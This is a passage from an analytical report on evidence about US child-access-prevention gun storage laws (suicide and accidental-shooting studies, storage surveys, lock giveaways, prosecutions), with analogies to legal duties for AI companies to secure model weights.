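The true ratio for adolescent suicide by other methods should be 1, because the law does not affect it, so the observed 0.91 must be *b*. Dividing 0.87 by 0.91 gives a corrected ratio of about 0.95 for adolescent firearm suicide, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.85 to 1.07. If adult firearm suicide is the control instead, *b* is 0.94 and the corrected ratio is 0.92, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.03. The estimated benefit falls from 13 per cent to 5 or 8 per cent, depending on the control, and both intervals include no benefit.

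The control estimates are uncertain, so the researchers repeated the calculation for every value within their margins of error. The value of *b* based on suicide by other methods could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.99, giving a corrected ratio from about 1.03 down to 0.88. The published interval of 0.85 to 1.07 does not include the uncertainty in *b*. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, an interval that included both would be roughly 0.83 to 1.09.

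CAP laws may still prevent some suicides. The interval of 0.85 to 1.07 covers anything from a 15 per cent reduction to a 7 per cent increase, and the most likely value is still a reduction. MacAllister's team conclude only that the effect was probably smaller than earlier work suggested. They add that surveys have found little difference in how owners store guns in states with and without the laws, which fits a small effect better than a large one.

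The correction's reliability depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the hidden factor affects all the outcomes equally. Kivisto's team had already adjusted for race and ethnicity, education, poverty, unemployment, alcohol consumption and region, so the factor would have to be something else. Better mental health care might reduce suicide by every method about equally, and the correction would then work well. A decline in gun ownership unrelated to the law would reduce only firearm suicide. The correction would miss this decline because it relies on changes in suicide by other methods, so even the corrected 0.95 would overstate the law's effect. A factor that mainly reduced suicide by other methods, such as barriers on bridges, would make the corrected figure understate the law's effect.

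The second assumption is that the laws have no effect on the control, which defenders of the original estimate can dispute. Suicide can be contagious among young people. If a storage law prevents some firearm suicides, fewer classmates and friends may go on to kill themselves by any method. The fall in other suicides would then be a benefit of the law, and the correction would wrongly remove it. MacAllister's team accept that this is possible in theory but know of no evidence for it, and point out that the indirect effect should be much smaller than the direct one. Other suicides fell by 9 per cent and firearm suicides by 13 per cent, so the indirect effect would have to be about two thirds as large as the direct one to explain the fall in other suicides.

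Substitution would distort the correction in the other direction. If some teenagers who could not get a gun used another method, the law would increase suicide by other methods, and the hidden factor would have to be stronger than it looks to produce a fall in those suicides. Suppose the law raised other suicides by 5 per cent. The corrected ratio for firearm suicide would then be 1.00, meaning no effect. If contagion instead lowered them by 3 per cent, the ratio would be 0.92. Athey's study found no visible substitution, but this is only partly reassuring, because a general decline in suicide in the states that passed laws could hide some switching between methods.

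Using adults as a control group is more open to dispute. MacAllister's team argue that most adults who die by firearm suicide are men, that men who live with guns nearly always own them, and that a lock does not stop the gun's owner. Only about a tenth of US adults live in a home with guns and own none. But if the laws put some people off buying guns, as Smart suggests, fewer adults would have a gun in a crisis, and the laws would reduce adult firearm suicides. Owners who lock up a gun to protect a child may also take a little longer to reach it.

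Other studies have found similar results, which makes Kivisto's pattern harder to treat as a fluke. MacAllister and colleagues report that Schell's 2020 model implied 1,075 fewer firearm suicides over six years if every state had a CAP law, and 805 fewer suicides by other methods. The 2024 study has a similar pattern across its ten policies. Schell and colleagues found no sign that other deaths rose to offset the fall in gun deaths, and the percentage effects on all suicides were only somewhat smaller than those on firearm suicides. Yet guns account for about half of American suicides, so a law that affected only firearm suicides should reduce the total by only about half as much in percentage terms. The result is reassuring about substitution, as Schell's team say, but it could equally be a sign of the hidden factor that MacAllister's team suspect.

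Hidden differences between states seem to explain the fall in suicides without guns better than contagion does. The adult figure is harder to interpret. CAP laws seem to prevent some adolescent firearm suicides, though probably fewer than the 13 per cent in the original estimate.

### Stricter laws and fewer accidental shootings

Most of these studies treat CAP laws as one policy, but Cannon and colleagues analyzed the four grades separately. They used the #NotAnAccident index, in which their employer, Everytown, collects news reports of children who unintentionally shoot themselves or somebody else. It lists 2,448 such shootings between 2015 and 2021, which killed 926 people and wounded 1,603. The ratios below compare states in each grade with states that had no storage law.

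| When the owner is liable | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knowingly or recklessly gives a child access | 1.06 | 0.85 to 1.31 |
| A child gains access to an unsecured gun | 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.94 |
| A child is likely to gain access | 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.78 |
| The gun is unlocked at any time when it is out of the owner's control | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

The weakest laws made no detectable difference, and each stricter level of law was associated with fewer shootings. If the laws caused the whole difference, the strictest would prevent almost three quarters of accidental shootings by children.

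However, these figures compare states with one another rather than with their own past. Only six states changed their laws during the seven years, and most did so too late for a before-and-after study. Cannon's team adjusted for household gun ownership, income, education, region and several other characteristics, but not for every lasting difference between states. They acknowledge that a state's laws may simply reflect its gun culture. Parents who vote for strict storage laws may well have locked up their guns before the law required it.

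Existing differences in attitudes to guns could produce the whole gradient without any law having an effect. States with the weakest laws may resemble states with none because their electorates are similar, while the strictest laws exist where people are already most cautious about guns. The figure of 0.28 is especially fragile because only two states were in the strictest grade in 2021, and one of them was Massachusetts, which had tied with New Jersey for the country's lowest firearm suicide rate in 2020. Children's accidental poisonings and drownings would be a useful negative control. If those were also rarest in the states with the strictest gun laws, careful parents would be a more likely explanation for the gradient than the laws.

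The data are incomplete because news organisations miss many shootings. Cannon's team say they do not know whether reporters miss more of them in strict states or in lax ones, so the error could go either way. The index is better in one respect than official death records, which often misclassify accidental shootings of children as homicides. The data come from a group that campaigns for storage laws, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the analysis. The group has published its list of incidents, which makes that possible.

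Other sources give some support for the ordering, though not for the size of the steps. Napoletano reports that the effects in RAND's fifth edition are clearest for laws against negligent storage. *Firearm Deaths among Youth in the United States, 2007–2016* also singles out negligence laws in its summary of earlier research. Many negligence laws apply only once a child has got hold of the gun, so Napoletano goes too far in concluding from the RAND results that preventing access works better than assigning blame afterwards.

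### Why the numbers do not transfer to model weights

A figure such as 8 per cent from these studies can't simply be applied to AI companies, because the same result can come about in very different ways. Suppose that a storage law reduces some kind of shooting by 8 per cent and that substitution is negligible. The death rate would be the same whether a tenth of careless owners obeyed the law and their locks stopped 80 per cent of the access that would have led to a shooting, or 80 per cent obeyed and their locks stopped a tenth of it.

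If gun storage laws achieve little because few owners obey them, a duty to secure model weights might achieve much more, since it would apply to only a few AI companies. But if the problem is that locks are easy to defeat, such a duty could achieve even less against a foreign intelligence agency.

Researchers could not easily use before-and-after comparisons of states to study laws on securing model weights. Shootings are common enough to count, but thefts of frontier weights would be rare and might never be discovered. A child who fires a gun usually found it at home, where the state's storage law applies, but weights stolen in a state without a security law could be used to cause harm in a state with one. The second state's law would then appear to have no benefit, even if every company there obeyed it. Because so few organizations hold frontier weights, a single large theft would also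 outweigh everything else in the data.

The gradient from weaker to stricter laws is more useful here than the effect sizes, because it concerns how legislators word a duty rather than how dangerous the object is. A law modelled on the weakest child-access prevention (CAP) laws would punish a developer only for handing weights to a thief or consciously ignoring a known risk. It would not cover a company that had never checked who could copy the files. The gun evidence gives little reason to expect much from such a law. A law modelled on the strictest grade would penalise inadequate security even without a theft, so enforcement would not depend on anyone noticing one. The gun data are too weak to show how much the stricter wording would help, and the intervals for the two middle grades overlap. But the data do suggest that legislatures should decide what triggers liability before debating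 the size of the fine.

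## Surveys and household studies of gun owners

A gun storage law can fail because owners ignore it or because teenagers get past the locks. Death rates cannot show which happened, so researchers have asked owners what they know about the law and how they store their guns, and have separately studied whether locked guns are safer.

### Knowledge of the law

*Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households* (Rowhani-Rahbar, Haviland and colleagues, 2021) used an online survey from the summer of 2019 of 4,030 adults in homes with guns, of whom 2,950 owned a gun themselves. In states with a CAP law, 36.7 per cent of owners correctly said their state had one, 15.3 per cent thought it had none, and 48.1 per cent were unsure.

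The 36.7 per cent figure probably overstates how many owners knew about their state's CAP law, because some must have guessed. In states without a CAP law, 18.1 per cent of owners believed that there was one. If owners who don't know the law guess "yes" at the same rate in CAP states, only about 23 per cent of owners there knew about theirs. Only 21.5 per cent of adults who lived with a gun but did not own it thought their state had the law, so most were unlikely to remind the owner of it.

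Owners were better informed about duties to report a lost or stolen gun. In states with such a duty, 64 per cent knew about it. But 44.7 per cent of owners in states without one also believed they had to report, so many people seem to assume that the law requires what they consider sensible.

Low awareness limits *c*, the share of holders who comply because of the duty. A storage law may still affect owners who have never heard of it, for instance by prompting a doctor or gun dealer to recommend a lock. Some of the owners who know about the law would have locked up their guns without it.

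### Storage in states with and without a law

Past surveys of gun storage were too infrequent to compare storage before and after each law. Researchers have to compare owners in different states at one time instead, so they can't tell whether a law made owners more careful or whether owners who were already careful supported the law.

*Child Access Prevention Laws and Firearm Storage* (2022) used the 2019 survey to compare owners in states with and without a negligent-storage law. After adjustment for other differences, owners in states with the law were no more likely to lock their guns. The paper concludes that these laws have "at best modest effects" on storage and that earlier research therefore overstated the lives they save.

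Two newer studies are somewhat more favourable to the laws. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,264 gun owners, nearly a third of whom kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. This was less common in CAP states, but after adjustment for other characteristics, the difference remained only in the states with the strictest laws. Cannon's team found the same pattern for accidental shootings, and the same objection applies, since owners in the strictest states may have been more cautious to begin with.

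Oliphant's team also found that CAP laws were associated with safer storage only in the counties with the lowest social vulnerability, a measure based on disadvantages such as poverty. Perhaps people there can more easily afford a safe or are more likely to hear about the law.

*Child access prevention laws and firearm storage practices among households with children* (Lu and Berg, 2026) used a much larger sample, 26,466 gun owners with children in 24 states. In states with CAP laws, 7.0 per cent of these households had a loaded, unlocked gun, against 11.8 per cent elsewhere. The rate was about 40 per cent lower in CAP states, before adjusting for other differences. After adjustment, the link between CAP laws and safer storage was stronger in states whose other gun laws were lax.

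An older study suggests the opposite. *State firearm laws, firearm ownership, and safety practices among families* (Prickett, Martin-Storey and Crosnoe, 2014) used data from 2005 on 8,100 families with preschool children. After adjusting for differences between families and states, it found that unsafe storage was least likely in states with both a CAP law and strong gun laws in general. The researchers suggested in HuffPost that parents may not know the specific law but do know that their state regulates guns heavily, and so take more care. If Lu and Berg are right, that explanation does not hold for parents today. The conflicting results are also a reason to distrust any claim about which states benefit most from these laws.

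Prickett's team found that 8 per cent of families had guns in states with a CAP law and strong gun laws, against 24 per cent in states with neither. Owners in the two groups stored their guns in much the same way. A child in the stricter states was about a third as likely to live with an unsafely stored gun, mainly because fewer families there owned guns. The laws may have discouraged some families from buying guns, but ownership was probably lower in those states anyway.

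### Current storage and the reasons for not locking

The best national figures come from a series of surveys of gun-owning parents by Matthew Miller, Deborah Azrael and others. *Firearm Storage in US Households With Children* (Miller and Azrael, 2022) reported clear progress between 2015 and 2021. Michigan Public's *About 7 million kids live in a home with a loaded and unlocked gun* (2026) describes the newest survey, of nearly 900 parents, which found that most of that progress had disappeared. The number of children exposed comes from the same study, as quoted in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026).

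| Year | Parents with at least one gun loaded and unlocked | Parents with all guns locked and unloaded | Children living with a loaded, unlocked gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 21% | 29% | 4.6 million |
| 2021 | 15% | 44% | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | 21% | 35% | 6.7 million |

More families with children had acquired guns, so the number of children did not fall in 2021. In the newest survey, parents of teenagers were less careful than parents of younger children. Miller points out that teenagers are at greater risk of suicide, so their parents have more reason to be careful.

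Estimates for all owners vary with the wording of the question. In early 2025, 37 per cent of people with guns at home said they did not keep all of them in a locked place, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Over 1 in 3 Adults in Households With Guns Do Not Store All in Locked Locations*. A study described in Rutgers Health's *Many Firearm Owners in the U.S. Store at Least One Gun Unlocked* showed 2,152 owners pictures of storage devices and asked about hidden guns separately. It found that 58.3 per cent had a gun that was hidden but unlocked, and 17.9 per cent had one that was neither hidden nor locked. Some owners may think of a hidden gun as secure and not mention it when a survey asks only about locks.

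Owners in the Rutgers study who left guns unlocked most often said that locks were unnecessary (49.3 per cent) or would prevent quick access in an emergency (44.8 per cent). Almost half of owners said they would consider locking up an unlocked gun to keep it from a child, but only 36.7 per cent would consider it to keep the gun from a teenager.

Many people still prefer quick access to a gun when a survey reminds them of the danger. In mid-2025, *Factors Associated With Prioritizing Quick Firearm Access Over Suicide Prevention* surveyed 2,873 adults with a gun at home. It asked whether it made more sense to lock a gun up to prevent suicide or to leave it unlocked for an emergency, even if that made someone in the home more likely to die by suicide. Leaving it unlocked was the choice of 36.5 per cent. Yet roughly 62 per cent of gun owners support a law requiring people to lock up guns at home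 when they are not using them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Survey finds broad, bipartisan support for gun violence prevention policies*. Some owners who support such a law are presumably thinking of other people's homes.

### Why deaths might fall when storage barely changes

The surveys are hard to reconcile with the studies that found CAP laws cut adolescent firearm suicide by 13 per cent. If owners hardly changed how they store their guns, it is unclear what prevented the deaths.

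A rough calculation shows how much storage would have to change. Miller told the broadcaster NPR, whose report Michigan Public carried, that locking guns up reduces the risk of firearm suicide threefold. Let *u* be the share of gun-owning homes with an unlocked gun, and set the risk to a teenager in a fully locked home at 1. The average risk is then

3*u* + (1 − *u*) = 1 + 2*u*.

About half of gun-owning parents of teenagers have an unlocked gun, which makes the average risk 2. The law would have to lower *u* from 50 to 37 per cent to reduce that risk by 13 per cent, to 1.74. A 5 per cent reduction, the lower of the two corrected estimates by MacAllister and colleagues, would require *u* to fall by only five percentage points.

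The 2019 survey included about 920 owners with children. Even if they were evenly divided between states with and without the law, the margin of error on the difference would be more than six percentage points. The survey could easily have missed a difference of five points, but it should have detected a difference of 13. Its results therefore conflict with the original estimate of the effect on suicide but not with the corrected one, which supports MacAllister's view that bias inflated the original estimate.

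Misreporting is another possible explanation. *Firearm safe storage practices among firearm owners in rural and urban households* warns that owners answering the government survey Lu and Berg used may not admit to unsafe storage, especially to a telephone interviewer. This may be why Lu and Berg's figures of 7.0 and 11.8 per cent are well below the 15 to 21 per cent in Miller's online surveys, although the states and years also differ.

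However, underreporting does not necessarily hide a law's effect. If a quarter of careless owners in every state claim to be careful, the proportional difference in unsafe storage between states stays the same. Owners who know that the law requires a lock also have an extra reason to falsely claim they use one, which would make storage in CAP states look better than it is. The true effect of the laws would then be smaller than the surveys suggest.

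The laws might also have changed storage in only a few homes where the danger was greatest. Suppose 4 per cent of gun-owning homes, all with unlocked guns, account for 30 per cent of the deaths. If a law persuaded half of those homes to lock up their guns, and locking prevented two thirds of the deaths there, total deaths would fall by 10 per cent. The share of gun-owning homes with an unlocked gun would fall by only two percentage points, a change too small for a survey of this size to detect.

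For suicide, this would require parents to know which children are in danger, and often they do not. According to *Prepped and ready* (Sullivant, Yeh and colleagues, 2024), about half of young people who have been suicidal have parents who are unaware of it. The explanation is more plausible for accidental shootings, since parents know when a small child is in the house.

Finally, surveys of gun owners miss people the law persuaded not to own a gun. If there were many of them, deaths could fall without any change in how the remaining owners store their guns. Bias in the death studies still seems to best explain most of the discrepancy, partly because it also explains the fall in suicides that didn't involve guns. Slightly safer storage, slightly lower gun ownership, or both could explain the rest.

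### Locked guns and suicide

Storage laws can save lives only if locks work. Researchers have mostly tested locks with case-control studies, which compare the homes of people who died with those of similar people who did not, or who died in another way. The best-known study, by Grossman and colleagues, covered suicides and accidental shootings by young people. According to *Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement* (Ketabchi, Gittelman and colleagues, 2024), it found that where owners had secured the guns and ammunition, the odds of a firearm suicide were almost 80 per cent lower and those of an accidental injury 85 per cent lower.

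*Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide* (Miller, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 606 people who died by suicide with a gun to 119 who used another method. All had lived in homes with guns. The data came from a government survey of deaths in 1993, which included interviews with relatives about the guns in the home. If locks keep people from guns, locked guns should be less common in the homes of those who shot themselves.

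Among adults, locking guns showed no clear protective effect. The odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.67 to 1.95. A figure below 1 would suggest that locking protects people. The ratio was 1.29 for men and 0.58 for women, but both intervals were wide and included 1. The researchers attribute the result to adults usually having the key or knowing the combination, men more often than women because men more often own the gun.

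The results for ages 15 to 20 were very different. All seven who had used another method came from homes where every gun was locked, while 26 of the 43 who had shot themselves came from homes with an unlocked gun. These numbers are small, but if locks made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 290 samples. The figures also show that locks often fail, since the other 17 had shot themselves even though their relatives said every gun in the home was locked.

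The results depend heavily on the comparison group. Shenassa and colleagues had earlier used the same 1993 data to compare firearm suicides with deaths from natural causes, and concluded that people who kept their guns locked or unloaded were at least 60 per cent less likely to die by firearm suicide. When they compared firearm suicides with other suicides, they too found no clear difference. Miller's team infer that comparing other suicides with natural deaths would have shown about the same apparent protection, even though locking up a gun cannot prevent suicide by other methods. People who lock up their guns probably differ in other ways that make suicide less likely.

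Miller's results also support, though imprecisely, the assumption that locks do little for adults. One of MacAllister's two corrections depends on this assumption. Miller's data are more than 30 years old and rely on relatives' memories of the guns.

### Teenagers' access to locked guns

In *Parental Firearm Storage and Their Teens’ Perceived Firearm Access in US Households*, Hastings, Carter and colleagues (2025) analysed survey answers from 487 pairs of gun-owning parents and teenagers aged 14 to 18, collected in the summer of 2020. Parents described how they stored each gun. The teenagers, none of whom had a gun of their own, estimated how long they would need to get and load one, or said they could not.

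Of the teenagers, 52.1 per cent said they could do it. Among those whose parents reported that every gun was locked and unloaded, 36.3 per cent said they could. Hastings's team cite an earlier study by Salhi and colleagues, which found that nearly a quarter of adolescents in homes with only locked guns believed they could get a loaded one within five minutes. According to Miller and colleagues, most parents in that study thought their child could not get a gun without an adult's help.

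Locks still make a difference, since the figures from Hastings's team imply that roughly seven in ten teenagers could get a gun if at least one was unlocked, compared with four in ten if all were locked. This difference is much smaller than the threefold one Miller estimated for suicide. Some teenagers may exaggerate their access, and some who could eventually find a key would not do so during a crisis. But if deaths fell only in proportion to access, a law would have to reduce the share of homes with an unlocked gun by about 23 percentage points, instead of 13, to cut adolescent firearm suicide by 13 per cent.

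Teenagers in homes with several unlocked guns were no more likely to report access to a gun than those in homes with only one. Locking three guns out of four may therefore do almost nothing to reduce a teenager's access.

### Free locks and counselling

Hospitals and community groups have tried to improve gun storage by giving owners advice and equipment. Ketabchi's team ran a trial at a children's hospital in Cincinnati in 2021 and 2022 with 200 gun-owning caregivers whose children had come to the emergency department for a psychiatric evaluation. All received counselling on how to keep guns and medicines from the child. Those who came on even-numbered dates also received two free cable locks, which run through the gun and stop it from firing.

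Four weeks later, 98.5 per cent of those given locks said all their guns were secure, against 97.1 per cent of those who had received only counselling. This is weak evidence against free locks, because only 28 of the 200 families had an unsecured gun at the start, so few could improve. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 30 percentage points, but a difference that large was impossible once nearly everyone in the counselling-only group reported secure guns. The trial also does not show how well counselling works, because every family received it and about a third did not answer the second survey.

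Other studies had more encouraging results. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes a randomised trial in which counselling with a cable lock improved reported storage seven days after the visit more than counselling alone did. Ketabchi's team also discusses a study by Uspal and colleagues in the Pacific Northwest, where families who received free or cheap devices improved their storage more often than those who did not. Ketabchi's team suggests that its own result may have differed partly because Uspal's team offered lock boxes.

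Sullivant's team held online seminars for parents and offered gun owners a free cable lock. Two weeks later, the share of owners using a cable lock had risen from 13.7 to 25.8 per cent. But the share using another kind of lock fell from 68.9 to 60.6 per cent, so some owners may only have switched from one kind of lock to another. The share with unlocked guns fell from 23.6 to 13.6 per cent. The study had no control group, and almost all the participants were university graduates who had chosen to attend a seminar on adolescent safety.

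Locking devices may be part of the problem. In *Understanding caregiver preferences for firearm locking devices in a pediatric emergency department*, 40 per cent of 139 caregivers with a gun at home used a safe and 20 per cent a cable lock. They cared most about how quickly they could reach the gun (47 per cent), followed by the strength of the device (45 per cent) and its cost (42 per cent). Giveaway programmes usually hand out cable or trigger locks, which are cheap but slow to remove. Some owners also don't know how to use cable locks. In *US Residents’ Recognition of Proper Use of Firearm Cable Locks*, owners recognised a correctly fitted one only 67 per cent of the time.

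Evidence from larger programmes is inconclusive. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives out free cable locks. *Household firearm access, storage, perceptions, and discussions among U.S. military veterans* found that 53.7 per cent of veterans with guns at home kept at least some of them unlocked in 2022, down from 66 per cent in a 2015 survey. But the surveys used different methods, and storage also improved among non-veterans in Washington State. Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, has held over 200,000 conversations with patients about gun safety. Its director of gun violence prevention told NPR that a substantial number of families stored their guns safely afterwards, but gave no comparison with families who had not had one.

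### Keys and convenience at AI companies

Locks restrain only people who can't open them, and most of the adults in Miller's study, whom locks did not noticeably protect, presumably could. Encryption likewise does not stop an engineer who is authorised to decrypt a model's weights. It also does not stop an outsider who steals that engineer's login, just as a lock does not stop a teenager who knows where a parent keeps the key. A duty that only requires encrypted storage would therefore not cover some of the most likely routes to the weights. RAND's SL3 measures address this by limiting what even authorised staff can do, which has no real equivalent in home gun storage.

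The finding about one unlocked gun probably applies even more strongly to weights, because a poorly protected copy is as useful to a thief as the best-protected one. Parents' descriptions of how they stored their guns were also a poor guide to whether their teenagers could get one. A regulator would learn more from hired experts who try to access the weights than from the company's account of its security.

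Of gun owners' reasons for not locking up their guns, the desire for quick access is the most likely to recur at an AI company. Ignorance of the law and the cost of equipment should matter much less to frontier developers than to gun owners. But researchers lose time when they have to wait for approval to work with the weights, and a company racing competitors may value that time highly. A penalty can make the delay worth accepting, and better-designed security can shorten it. Providing free security tools, like giving gun owners free locks, would not solve this problem if the tools slowed everyone down.

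Smaller companies that run a licensed model on their own machines may benefit more from help, such as security tests or suitable equipment provided by the government. Even for guns, it is unknown whether help works better than the threat of a fine, because the trials tested only help and the surveys covered only laws. This would be easier to find out with companies, because a regulator could impose the same duty on all the smaller ones, offer free help to a randomly chosen half, and later send testers to try to break into both groups' systems.

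## Prosecution records under gun storage laws

A gun owner's risk of being fined depends on how often prosecutors bring charges. Nobody appears to keep a national count of charges under child access prevention (CAP) laws, so most figures come from journalists who looked up shootings and checked what happened to the adults.

### How often prosecutors bring charges

The most complete count covers fatal accidents. Reporters from the Associated Press and USA TODAY examined every case they could find from 2014 to 2016 in which a child under 12 died after they or another child fired a gun. CBS News ran the investigation as *A gunshot and a child dies*. The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence, gives the exact number of prosecutions.

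Two news analyses provide counts for school shootings. The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by the Daily Herald, traced the guns that minors had used in school shootings since 1999. A 2023 Associated Press review, published in The Independent, searched a database of gun incidents at schools for adults who had faced charges. The best source on prosecutions under a storage law itself is *How likely charges will be filed after 4-year-old unintentionally shot, killed* (2023) by ABC13, a Houston television station, which obtained the district attorney's records for Harris County, Texas, since the state's law took effect.

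| What the journalists counted | Cases | Adults charged or punished |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal gun accidents involving children under 12, 2014–2016 | 152 | 72 cases led to charges; 50 people convicted |
| School shootings by minors since 1999 with a gun from home, relatives or friends | 84 | 4 owners punished for failing to lock up the gun |
| Gun incidents at schools since 1970 | Over 2,000 | At least 11 charged |
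| Breaches of the Texas storage law in Harris County, 1995–2022 | Unknown | 83 charged; fewer than half fined, put on probation or jailed |

Prosecutors brought charges after 47 per cent of the fatal accidents. Just under half of the people convicted received probation, and the rest were typically sentenced to about four years. The 47 per cent figure does not measure how often child access prevention laws are enforced, because many of the charges were for manslaughter or child abuse and some of the deaths occurred in states without a storage law.

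The Post's figure of 4 in 84, about 5 per cent, is a better guide to school shootings than the 11 adults in over 2,000 incidents, because many of those incidents didn't involve a parent's gun. Prosecutors in Harris County, which has more than four million people, charged about three people a year. Most of those cases ended in dismissal or in deferred adjudication, in which the court drops the case if the defendant meets certain conditions. The records don't show how many owners broke the law without being charged.

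Whether prosecutors file charges depends heavily on where the shooting happens. In 2015 prosecutors in North Carolina charged a babysitter with manslaughter after a two-year-old shot herself with a shotgun left on a table. Two months later, prosecutors in Colorado declined to charge a babysitter whose loaded pistol a boy had used to shoot his brother. According to WUWM (2024), a Milwaukee radio station, prosecutors there routinely charge parents with felonies after such shootings.

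People with a felony conviction, who may not possess a gun at all, were the one consistent exception. Nearly all of those involved in the 152 deaths faced charges. A prosecutor has to prove only that such a person had the gun, whereas a negligence charge requires a judgement about how careless the person was. The overall rate of 47 per cent must therefore overstate the risk of charges for people who had the gun legally.

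### Why charges usually follow an injury

Authorities often apply gun storage laws only after a child has used or carried a gun, according to KERA News' *Most Americans Support Safe Gun Storage Laws, According To New Poll*.

Even an early warning may not lead to a charge. In 2014 a 12-year-old in Durham, North Carolina, accidentally killed his nine-year-old brother, Christian Pittman, with a shotgun. The prosecutor, Cindy Kenney, told the reporters that someone had earlier seen the children chasing one another with guns and had called the child welfare agency. Kenney said a social worker then warned their mother, Amy Pittman, that leaving guns near unsupervised children was illegal and offered to buy her a safe. Pittman denies that anyone contacted her. She faced charges only after the death, and went to prison for involuntary manslaughter and child abuse.

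Kenney did not charge Pittman's boyfriend, who owned the guns, because he had no legal duty to keep the children safe. The case therefore enforced only a parent's duty to a child.

When a child dies, prosecutors often think the parents have suffered enough. Jennifer Collins, a legal scholar who studied parents whose children had drowned in pools or died in hot cars, called this a "suffering discount". About half of her cases ended in prosecution, about the same share as for gun accidents, so the reluctance seems to have more to do with bereaved parents than with guns. Texas law reflects some of this sympathy by making investigators wait at least seven days after the child's death before they arrest or charge a parent. The Harris County district attorney's office told ABC13 that parents who owned the gun rarely face charges, because grand juries usually consider the loss of the child punishment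 enough.

Cases in states with gun storage laws often lead to misdemeanour charges, gun policy researcher Jon Vernick told The Christian Science Monitor (*What is Detroit doing to address child shootings?*). In Texas, the maximum penalty, even after a death, is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. ABC13 described a case in which a father who had left his gun on the kitchen table spent 30 days in jail and the mother received deferred adjudication.

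### The Crumbley and Gray cases

The best-known convictions of parents after a child's shooting did not rest on a storage law. In November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan with a pistol his parents had bought for him. Michigan had no child access prevention (CAP) law at the time (RAND, *Will Charging the Parents of School Shooters Help Prevent School Shootings?*, 2024). Prosecutors instead charged Jennifer and James Crumbley with four counts each of involuntary manslaughter.

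Prosecutors did not have to prove that the parents knew of their son's plan. They argued that both parents had been grossly negligent in storing the gun and ammunition where he could reach them and in missing repeated chances to stop him. The defence could argue that the son's crime, and not the parents' carelessness, had caused the deaths. Michigan's Court of Appeals let the case go to trial, according to Michigan Public (2023). It reasoned that the murders would not have happened if the parents had not bought the gun, or if they had taken their son home after school staff discovered his disturbing drawings. Separate juries convicted the parents in 2024, and each parent was sentenced to 10 to 15 years in prison.

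Both parents have appealed. Jennifer Crumbley argued that prosecutors had spoiled her trial by failing to disclose details about two major witnesses, according to the Associated Press (2025). The trial judge agreed that prosecutors had wilfully withheld evidence from both defendants but refused new trials because the evidence would probably not have changed the verdicts. Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025) reported that she would stay in prison during her appeal. Berg's *Michigan Court of Appeals won't hear Oxford shooter's parents' appeals separately* (2025) reported that the court would hear the two cases together. The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

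Jennifer Crumbley's main legal argument also matters for other custodial duties. CBS News' *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions* reports her lawyer's argument that she had no legal duty to prevent her son's intentional crimes and did not know of any "specific dangerous tendencies". If the court accepts that she had no such duty, prosecutors in states without a storage law will find it much harder to bring similar cases. A storage law avoids this problem by requiring the owner to secure the gun, whether or not the owner has a duty to control the child.

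Colin Gray's case in Georgia went further. In September 2024 his 14-year-old son, Colt, killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School with a rifle that Gray had given him for Christmas. Georgia's law against recklessly supplying a gun to a minor would not have applied because it covers only pistols and revolvers. But under Georgia law, anyone who causes a child's death by committing cruelty to children is guilty of second-degree murder (Brumback, 2026, *Father who gave gun to Apalachee High School shooter sentenced*). In March 2026 a jury convicted Gray of second-degree murder for the deaths of the two students and involuntary manslaughter for those of the two teachers. The remaining counts were 18 of cruelty to children and five of reckless conduct (Giffords, *A Tale of Two School Shootings*).

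The evidence about what Gray knew was strong. Police had warned him in 2023 to restrict his son's access to guns, and he bought the rifle months later. Pictures and articles about an earlier school massacre hung on the boy's bedroom wall. His estranged wife told investigators that weeks before the shooting she had asked him to secure his guns. The defence replied that the son had hidden how deeply he was involved with an online community obsessed with mass shooters, and that Gray had been trying to get him treatment.

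In July 2026, the judge sentenced Gray to 15 years. Prosecutors had asked for 80 and the defence for 10. Hits FM's *Father sentenced to 15 years in prison in Georgia high school shooting* reports that the judge told Gray "you wouldn't be here today" if he had used gun locks or removed the ammunition. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Colin Gray father of the Georgia school shooter asks for new trial* (2026) reports that Gray's lawyers asked for a new trial the following week, arguing that the verdict went against the weight of the evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled on that motion.

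In 2015, Brad Smith, the district attorney in Gray's case, had declined to charge the parents of a three-year-old who found a handgun in his father's truck and fatally shot himself. Smith wrote that the parents' failure to take more precautions was not criminally negligent. Unlike Gray, those parents apparently had not received repeated warnings about a particular child.

Most negligent-storage laws would not require such warnings. Michigan's CAP law took effect in February 2024, and the next day a two-year-old in Flint shot herself in the face with an unsecured revolver. Her father, Michael Tolbert, became the first parent charged under the law. *Can Parents Go to Jail for a Child's Gun Violence?* reports that he pleaded no contest to nine charges, including second-degree child abuse and the storage offence, and received just over ten years. His daughter survived, yet his sentence is about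 as long as each of the Crumbleys' minimum terms. It is unclear how much of his sentence is due to the storage charge.

### What rare prosecutions can deter

A rough calculation suggests that the threat of prosecution is small. In 2015, about 4.6 million children lived in homes with a loaded, unlocked gun. Assuming two children per home, that is 2.3 million homes. The index that Cannon and colleagues used contains about 350 accidental shootings by children a year. If all of these happened in such homes, each home had about a 1 in 6,600 chance of one in a given year. If prosecutors brought charges in half of the cases, as they did after fatal accidents, the yearly chance of a charge was about 1 in 13,000 per home.

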